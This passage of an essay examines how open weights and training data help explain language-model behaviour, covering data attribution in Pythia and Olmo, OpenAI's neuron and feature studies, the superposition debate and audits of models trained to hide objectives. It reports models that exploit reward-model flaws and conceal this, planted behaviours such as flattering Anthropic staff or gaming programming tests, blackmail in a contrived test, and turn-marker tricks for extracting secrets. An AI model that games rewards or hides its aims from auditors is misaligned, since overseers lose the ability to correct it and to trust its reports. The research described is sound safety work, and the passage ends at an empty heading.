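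Ben Schmidt had wanted GPT-4's data so that he could look for the sources of its biases. With Pythia, researchers can also test a suspected source by changing the data and repeating the training. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 percent of training for four of the models, using the same text in the same order but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On a test of pronouns and occupations, all four models then chose the stereotyped pronoun less often. The largest, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Nothing else had changed, so the pronouns must have caused the difference. Touvron and colleagues had found a similar bias in LLaMA, but without the training text nobody could rerun the training to find its source.

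Gary Marcus had complained that outsiders could not tell which problems were new to GPT-4. Outsiders have the same difficulty with models whose weights are published but whose training data is secret. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which a model's test scores rose as much when researchers rewarded it for the wrong things as when they rewarded correct answers. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions in training. Researchers who have the training text can search it for those questions. To rule this out in one set of their own experiments, Ettinger and colleagues checked the problems against all the earlier training text. A search for exact wording will miss a paraphrased question, as the experiment with renamed variables suggests, so finding no matches is good evidence but not proof that the problems were new to the model.

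OpenAI had also kept its instructions to raters private. *The Open-Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Manchanda, Boettcher and colleagues, 2024) argues that without the raw feedback, outsiders can hardly judge what training on human feedback achieves. Researchers had a chance to judge this for one model, Olmo 3, because its pairs of answers were published.

### From a behaviour back to its cause

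Post-training made Olmo 3 more capable, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had traced part of this change to individual training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a similar case in OLMo 2. Goodfire used probes of the model's internal activity to rank the training pairs, then removed the 30,000 most suspect pairs, or swapped which answer counted as preferred, and repeated that stage of training. The retrained models gave fewer harmful answers.

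These experiments needed both the weights and the data. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that weights contain no links back to the text that shaped them, so researchers also need the data to study where a network stores something from a given source.

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech tried to trace a broader ability, reasoning about other people's feelings and intentions. They used "influence functions", which estimate how much each document shaped a model's answers. The method is too slow for trillions of tokens, so they sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's data. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, answers to social questions depended unusually heavily on stories, customer-support exchanges and other conversational writing. The team then made the model "unlearn"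 the most influential literary documents. This lowered its social-reasoning score more than unlearning randomly chosen literary documents did, which suggests that the influence was real.

Defenders of open data can cite all this as evidence that open data considerably narrows the plausible explanations of a behaviour. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, said that with Olmo "we didn't have to guess" which part of the training had produced an effect. Ai2 argues that independent researchers have found problems in its models that would have stayed hidden in a closed one. The argument is strong when somebody has already noticed a behaviour and wants to know its cause. A customer who saw GPT-4's answers change between March and June 2023 could only speculate about the cause, but with Olmo 3 she could compare checkpoints and rerun the training stage she suspected.

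### What a complete record leaves open

Even a known behaviour may be hard to explain from the training data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove behaviours from OLMo, such as telling users "your feelings are valid". They deleted the training examples that displayed a behaviour and trained the model again, but most of the behaviours barely changed.

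In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind, looked for the source of traits in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date. Developers often train one model on another's answers, as the makers of Alpaca did, and these two traits seemed to pass from the model that wrote the answers to the model trained on them. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still could not identify the examples responsible.

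One hypothesis they list is that the remaining examples contain the trait in a form too mild for a filter to catch. Another is "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated answers, provided that both models started from the same weights. If that happened, someone could read every example and find nothing wrong.

Goodfire had more success with filtering, perhaps because each of its examples marked one answer as better than another, which makes the lesson more explicit. But it explained only part of the increase in harmful compliance.

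Behaviour that nobody has noticed is harder still. Goodfire developed a method that uses the training pairs to predict what a model will do more often after training. It showed that training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This was harmless, but no tester would have thought to look for it. The result supports the case for open data, since the method needed the training pairs, but it also shows that a developer can publish every example without knowing what the examples have taught the model. In the same month, Ai2's *What a crowdsourced game revealed about steering Olmo 3* described how players exploited unexpected behaviours in the model.

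A training record lists the situations a model has already met. An examiner who wants to predict what the model will do in a new situation has to know what it learned from the earlier ones, and several lessons can fit the same examples. A model that always gave honest answers in training may have learned to be honest, or to be honest only when someone is likely to check. The data can make one of these lessons more plausible, for instance if it contains many stories about machines that deceive their inspectors, but it cannot show which one the model learned.

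Researchers study fully open models much as biologists study fruit flies, and Goodfire calls these models "model organisms". Biderman and colleagues released Pythia partly because, they wrote, "very little is known" about how and why large models succeed. Although they knew everything that went into Pythia, they had to run experiments to find out whether it best memorized text from late in its training.

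### How far this carries over to GPT-4

These models are much smaller than GPT-4 reportedly was. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, compared with about 1.8 trillion in the leaked account of GPT-4. By the same rule as before, training it on about 5.8 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. The largest Pythia model used about a thousandth of that estimate. A smaller model is not always weaker, because training methods have improved since 2023. Olmo 3.1 Think, an updated version from December 2025, scored 78 percent on a difficult 2025 mathematics competition, which GPT-4 would most likely have failed.

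Some results carry over from small models to larger ones. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. But that model is only about twice the size of the next one down, and an average score can hide changes in particular behaviours. In Pythia, the link between how often a fact appeared in the training data and how accurately the model reproduced it was largely absent below 2.8 billion weights, so someone who had studied only the smaller models would have missed it. GPT-4 may likewise have had traits that would not appear in any model of Olmo's size.

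Pythia's findings about memorization and bias are therefore weak evidence about GPT-4. But GPT-4 would probably also be hard to predict from its training record, since a larger network trained on more text is unlikely to be easier to predict.

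## What OpenAI could read in its own models

OpenAI had as complete a record of GPT-4 as EleutherAI had of Pythia. It held the weights, the training text and the instructions to its raters, and had enough computing power to run any test it wanted. Bowman's survey reported in spring 2023 that researchers at such companies could not interpret their models, but a summary of opinion across a field is weak evidence about one company. OpenAI provided better evidence when it tried to interpret two of its own models and published the results.

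### Labelling the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI started with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion weights and 307,200 neurons. A neuron is a unit in the network that combines numbers from earlier in the calculation into a single number, its activity, which is high on some inputs and close to zero on others. When the activity is high, researchers say that the neuron "fires". If every neuron fired for one recognisable reason, somebody could label each one, which would be a first step towards reading the network. Researchers had labelled neurons by hand, a few at a time, but this was far too slow for a large model.

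In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave the job to GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They repeated three steps for every neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads some passages marked with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
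2. GPT-4 receives the explanation and some text without the activity, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activity and gives a score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe this as applying language models to themselves. The prediction step is the clever part, because a label that only sounds plausible will produce bad predictions.

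According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, more than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and most of the neurons it explained well were not very interesting. The method also worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. This suggested that it would work poorly on GPT-4, which by the leaked figures was more than a thousand times the size of GPT-2 XL.

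An explanation could score well and still be inaccurate. One unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" also scored well, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) later noted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations in two harder ways. A neuron had to fire on all the texts that mentioned the concept and on no others, and altering its activity had to change how GPT-2 XL handled the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. Outsiders could run these tests because OpenAI had published GPT-2 XL's weights.

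OpenAI acknowledged that the explanations described when a neuron fires but not how the network uses that signal. A neuron that fires on full stops might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the network count sentences. The company hoped eventually to use such methods to find safety problems in its largest models, but thought the methods were still a long way from revealing dishonesty.

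### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

The following year OpenAI turned to GPT-4 itself. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on it, a second network that splits the first one's activity into many separate "features" that people may be able to name. They applied it to a single layer, about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. At each token, the activity there is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder converts x into a far longer list, z, with one entry for each of 16 million features, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

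z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

Training sets the values of W, V and b, and x̂ is the rebuilt activity. TopK keeps the k largest entries in the list, where k is a small number chosen in advance, and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few features are active at a time, the autoencoder can do this well only if each feature stands for something that recurs in text. One feature OpenAI published is active on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

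To measure how much of GPT-4 the features captured, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations x with the reconstruction x̂ while GPT-4 was running. GPT-4's predictions became worse. Because loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, the damage can be expressed as compute. GPT-4 with the replacement did about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. On the leaked figures, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

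The same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent on a measure that earlier researchers had used. That measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the layer's activity to zero, which is so severe that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues reported this score only in a footnote.

The 10 percent figure overstates how much OpenAI could read. The replacement affected one layer, and the rest of GPT-4 ran as usual. The figure also counts every feature that helps to rebuild the activity, whether or not anyone can tell what it stands for, and many of the features fired with no clear pattern. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, perhaps 50 words, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) adds that the company had no good way to check its interpretations,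 and that a full map of such a model might need billions or trillions of features. OpenAI would then still have to work out how GPT-4 computes the features and uses them in later layers.

OpenAI released the code, autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 model, and a website for browsing GPT-4's features. Outsiders could judge whether the features' labels seemed right, but they could not repeat the replacement test on GPT-4 without its weights, so they had to take the 10 percent figure on trust.

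### Whether OpenAI knew more than it published

When it announced the autoencoder, OpenAI wrote that it did not understand "how to make sense of the neural activity within language models". Engineers can assess a car from the specifications of its parts, but a neural network does not separate into identifiable components, so OpenAI thought nobody could reason about its safety in the same way.

Ilya Sutskever co-authored both studies. He probably had no explanation of GPT-4's answers to hide when he spoke of "magic" in March 2023, since a study he co-authored two months later could explain about one in 300 neurons in a much older model.

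OpenAI's competitors were not far ahead of what it had published, which suggests that it was not hiding an ability to read its models. Ignorance may still be convenient for OpenAI, because nobody can demand that a company disclose what it does not know. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its rival Anthropic, made the same admission on behalf of the whole industry. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If that guess is right, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

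Amodei also applied this to alignment, writing that developers who do not understand a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. He had some reason to stress the problem, because his essay argues for more interpretability research and for limits on chip exports to China that would give that research more time. Still, he was describing a serious defect in his own company's products. He was also optimistic, and said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten years.

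OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to explain away than anything either company wrote. That summer its staff struggled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, the company that had traced some of Olmo's harmful answers to its training pairs, and considered buying it. In November OpenAI also chose Goodfire as one of four outside organisations to assess its models' alignment and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A developer that could secretly read its models would hardly have needed to consider spending $5 billion on help. It is therefore very unlikely that OpenAI could secretly read GPT-4 in 2023.

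Developers can read more in their models now than they could in 2023. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* a way to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its reply. They think these concepts accompany a much larger amount of automatic processing, most of which their method does not reach.

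### Superposition

OpenAI's failure to read GPT-4 could have been due to the network or to the tools. If language models store their concepts tangled together, better tools would be of limited help. For several years most interpretability researchers believed that models do store concepts this way. Amodei recalls that when his colleagues first examined language models, some neurons made sense at once, but most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Researchers call these mixed neurons "polysemantic". The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

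For example, a network with only two neurons could record five concepts. The activity of the two neurons can be plotted as a point on a flat surface, with each concept as a direction from the centre. Only two directions on the surface can be at right angles, but five will fit if they are 72 degrees apart, like the points of a star. When one concept is present at full strength, the reading for each of its two neighbours is 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) instead of zero, and a simple threshold can remove readings that low. Errors arise when two concepts occur together. If they lie on either side of a third, the reading for the third is 0.62 even though it is absent.

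In real text, almost every concept is absent almost all the time, so such collisions would be rare. The network can represent three extra concepts in exchange for an occasional mistake. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles, so this trade-off improves as networks grow.

Sharing neurons among concepts makes the network harder to read. In the example, one neuron takes part in all five concepts and the other in four, so researchers could tell very little from either one alone about which concept is present. They would first have to find the five directions. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do that, which is why Gao and colleagues looked for features in GPT-4 instead of labelling its neurons.

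Superposition is an explanation for polysemantic neurons, however, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, warns against treating the two as the same thing. If a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts. But a neuron can also respond to several concepts for other reasons, so polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition.

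### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Nick Cammarata thinks the field made this mistake and that he helped to make it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread the evidence and that most neurons are readable as they stand. He and Chris Olah had found the example that introduced researchers to superposition, and Bills and colleagues credit him with the later initial idea for OpenAI's 2023 neuron study. He now works at Goodfire. Altman took a particular interest in his work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

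The old evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review report, gives Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another example, the network seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons to store it for later use. Cammarata re-examined this example and found that nothing later in the network uses that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second example of the right kind.

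He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training images the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The original neurons therefore seem to have been hard to interpret because the old design learned badly in its later layers and weak tools made those layers look worse.

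Cammarata's most telling experiment varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will combine more unrelated concepts in the same neurons, since it has less room. He found instead that its neurons represented broader categories. One neuron covered every kind of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is good evidence against superposition in that network. But recognising images is a much narrower task than writing text, and a language model may have far more concepts to fit into limited space.

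For language models he relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts the two "poles" separately. By his preliminary estimate, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He found similar results in models with trillions of weights. Many apparent second jobs grew out of the first. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In other cases the labelling tool caused the confusion. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to fire on unrelated text because the tool looked only at the preceding words, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

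Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons in the 2023 study at 1.7 percent, using a looser standard than the score of 0.8 that about 0.3 percent had met. This figure is not directly comparable with the 90 percent, which comes from a different model, different tools and a different definition of success. He warns that the 90 percent depends on how much weak activity one counts and what counts as a single job, and he advises readers not to rely on the number too heavily. Anyone could apply the newer tools to GPT-2 XL, whose weights are public. If most of its neurons then became readable, the improvement would be due to the tools.

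The argument also casts some doubt on what OpenAI found in GPT-4. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), which summarizes the essay, Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly reproduce existing neurons. If that was true of GPT-4, OpenAI had built 16 million features to stand in for neurons it could have studied directly.

### Tests on newer language models

A technical paper co-written by Cammarata, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each piece of text, the researchers switched off the 92.2 percent of expert neurons with the weakest activity, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. The model can therefore perform almost as well on a given text with a small minority of its expert neurons, which leaves fewer to read.

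They then traced what makes each neuron fire and how later neurons use it. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, much as the MIT team had GPT-6 Astra work on raw weights. Given only a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It could also write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

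The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison was with random passages, most of which have nothing to do with the neuron. A harder test would use near misses, such as a plain "stop" for the unit that fires on "don't stop". In a more convincing experiment, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the missing activity with values that the other model had guessed from the description. On text where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. That is progress, because the 2023 explanations had failed when outsiders tested them for causal effects. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and their descriptions fit strong firings better than weak ones.

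Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A firing neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activity, to the model's running calculation. Shone and Dunlap translated those numbers into words with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

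One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. It adds "John" in both cases, although the two subjects look unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron fires had not mentioned the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

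That figure measures what a neuron adds at one moment, so it is consistent with the earlier observation that many neurons fire on a variety of texts, but it suggests that this variety is less of a problem than it seemed. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. Someone looking for Adam Kalai's birthday in a network would therefore have to read a group of neurons together.

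All these results come from models with published weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regretted that nobody could tell whether the techniques work on the leading companies' closed models, but thought it reasonable to expect that some do. OpenAI's employees could try the techniques on GPT-4, but secrecy prevents outsiders from doing the same to find out how unreadable the model is.

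### Doubts about the cleaner picture

The news site Newsroom America (2026) reports two of the objections other researchers raised to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

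Potts does not oppose interpretability research. In 2025 he wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Goodfire helped to organise, and described the field's successes as rising fast. His charge that the essay was a hunch was fair in October, when the evidence on language models was a preliminary audit. The November papers partly answer that charge. They do less to answer his other complaint, because a clear label for every neuron would still leave most of the work undone.

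Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent are estimates of different things, so both could be roughly right. Cammarata estimated how many neurons have one main function. Hilton estimated how much of the model's workings anyone understands, including how the neurons act together. That share probably can't be measured exactly, so his figure is best taken as an expert's judgement that it is tiny.

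Later in November, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons have to act together. Goodfire's figure for how few neurons a model needs came from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. They allowed each model's loss to rise by the same 2.9 percent and measured the smallest share of neurons that kept it within that limit. In all four families of ordinary, non-mixture models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold:

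| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire had tested. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8 percent, but had left alone an additional expert that processes every token. With that expert included, they had kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. The model could have managed with 12 percent if they had ranked all the neurons together.

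These results do not test the claim about single neurons, since a neuron may have a clear job and still be one of 286,000 that a model needs to predict the next token. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90 percent figure but planned a labelling study to do so. The results do show that an interpreter has more to read at every step in larger models, even if each piece is legible. GPT-4 was reportedly far larger than any of the 23 models.

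### From a label to a guarantee

Most of this dispute is about naming what a neuron does. To explain a decision, researchers also have to find the links between features and show that breaking a link changes the answer. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found that a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The label "Texas" alone would not have revealed this chain, because Texas might appear in a model's activity for many reasons, and the model could have memorised the answer from a quiz.

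Anthropic could trace such a chain for a short question with a known route to the answer. By 2025 it had found only a small number of them, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. Longer answers are difficult because of the number of neurons involved. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 200-token reply involves about 57 million instances of a neuron doing something that matters. Many of these would be the same neurons doing the same thing, and a good explanation would group them. But a person or an AI agent has to find the right groups, and a rise in loss of only 2.9 percent does not guarantee that the grouping has kept the part of the calculation that settled a particular decision.

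Verifying alignment is harder still, because it concerns decisions that the model has not yet made. Suppose a hidden trigger that makes a model write sabotaged code affects one token in a million. If an interpreter discards the neurons responsible, the loss on that token rises from 2 to 12, but the average loss rises by only 0.00001, or about 0.0005 percent. Nobody would notice that when a rise of 2.9 percent is permitted. The interpreter could explain nearly everything the model does on ordinary text and still miss the sabotage she was looking for.

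The unexplained neurons are a problem too. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons. If 2 to 4 percent of them remained unexplained, as Cammarata estimates for the poles of Qwen3-32B, something could go unseen in roughly 27,000 to 53,000 neurons. Even a readable set of neurons might not include one labelled "deception". A model could deceive a user through a combination of neurons that are each harmless alone, such as ones for recognising an auditor, recalling the true answer and choosing a different one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons can already help an auditor find behaviours that somebody has hidden in a model, but finding some hidden behaviours does not rule out others.

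*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how Hilton's colleagues at the Alignment Research Center hope to rule out catastrophic failures. Researchers would watch a model during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. They would use that record to build an estimator, a procedure that uses the algorithm the model has learned to calculate how it will behave. Given a description of the inputs the model will meet, the estimator would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if nobody had ever seen the model fail. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability. This comes much closer to verification than a list of labelled neurons does. Winer calls it a "hoped-for pipeline", and it depends on estimators that work for a wide range of computations, which the center is still trying to develop.

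## An experiment on what each kind of access reveals

The Alignment Research Center has not yet built its estimators, so for now an outside examiner has to search a model for faults. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, an experiment on how well such a search, or audit, works with different kinds of access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an aim, trained it to conceal the aim, and had four teams of researchers look for it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and the fourth had only API access, like GPT-4's customers in 2023.

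### A model with a concealed aim

Reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during post-training, have flaws that a language model can learn to exploit instead of helping the user. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to deliberately exploit these flaws to get high scores from reward models.

They began by inventing 52 flaws in reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whether or not chocolate suits the dish. They produced documents that described the flaws as genuine research findings, and trained the model on those documents. Then they trained the model to exploit some of the flaws in its answers, and finally not to reveal this when asked.

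The finished model also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models were supposed to rate highly, rather than a set of separate habits. That made it a reasonable stand-in for a misaligned model, which might misbehave in situations nobody had tested.

The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what it was or how Anthropic had trained the model. They had three days to find its worrying behaviours and their cause. All three teams with access to the weights and data identified the model's aim, but the team with only API access did not.

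### How the winning teams found it

The most direct method was to search the training data, which contained the invented documents. A team that looked for passages about AI models or their training could find these documents and read about the flaws in plain English. This required no knowledge of neural networks, but the team needed some idea of what to search for because the collection was far too large to read.

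A sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into features that people may be able to name, could supply that idea. A team could give the model an ordinary request and see which features were active before it answered. If a feature for flaws in reward models was active during a request for a recipe, the team had something odd to explain and a subject to look up in the data. The active feature was also some evidence that the model was using that material. The documents alone could not provide this evidence, because a model trains on a great deal of text that never affects how it treats a user.

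The teams also tried to trick the model into revealing its secret. A chat model processes a conversation as one long text, with markers showing whose turn it is. Anthropic had trained this model to hide its secret in the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that places the marker for a user's turn at the end of the text, so that the model writes the next user message itself. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) explain in *AuditBench* that such messages can reveal things a model has learned to hide as the assistant. The examiner doesn't need to look inside the network, but does need to control the raw text, including the markers, which companies' chat services usually add themselves.

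The API-only team could ask for as many recipes as it liked and might well have noticed the chocolate. But a preference for chocolate has many possible explanations, and the team had no documents to search for the right one.

### Weights or data

The experiment tested only two of the four possible combinations of access:

| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| **With weights** | Three teams, all successful | No team |
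| **API only** | No team | One team, unsuccessful |

The result cannot show whether the winning teams needed the weights, the data, or both. Even the comparison between more and less access depends on one losing team, which may have been less skilled or less lucky. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API-only team.

A team with the data and an API would probably have won, since searching text doesn't require the weights. It is harder to judge from the 2025 game how a team with the weights but no data would have done. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, another group at Anthropic, provided some evidence in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They had AI agents audit the same model using a tool that describes a network's activity in English. The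 agents could find the root cause of the model's misalignment without access to its training data, which earlier work on this model had relied on.

The tool consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy receives the numbers that make up the model's activity at some point in a text and writes a description of them. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the first copy has to put as much information as it can into the description. In the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activity.

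This training does not directly reward true descriptions, and some descriptions contain false details. When the text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is still usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. An auditor can get ideas from the descriptions but has to confirm those ideas another way.

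The training data is one way to confirm the descriptions. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts that somebody had translated into English next to answers still in the original language. They had used the weights to form a hypothesis and the data to find the cause, so a regulator who could demand only one of the two would lose something.

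### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single model with a single secret is a narrow basis for comparing methods. Sheshadri and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, built a larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours included quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total.

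The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the model under audit but did not have the training data. The researchers compared how it did with various additional tools. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The auditor made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

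| Added tool | Uses internal activity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text without the chat format, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| A set of ready-made test conversations | No | 30.9% |
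| Pushing the activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the network's internals. Without the helper model, which produced many varied prompts at once, they did no better than ordinary chat. Pushing the models towards honesty, much as Li and colleagues did with LLaMA, made the results worse. The models often gave false reports of their own faults, and the agent wasted effort on them.

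Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. Some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version, the agent discovered the scepticism in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. With two of the tools that use no internal activity, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, and the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

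These results are compatible with those of March 2025, even though the one team without access to the network's insides lost then. That team also lacked the training data, which none of the agents in *AuditBench* had. The best tools in *AuditBench* need control of the raw text, which anyone running a downloaded model has. Publishing a model's weights can therefore help an auditor even if nobody can read them, because she can then put any text through the model.

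The comparison also measures the agent as much as the tools. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent could have a model continue plain text, it never did so. A more capable agent, or a person, might get more out of a sparse autoencoder. The 2026 results with Haiku 4.5 don't show that looking inside a model is useless.

### When there may be nothing to find

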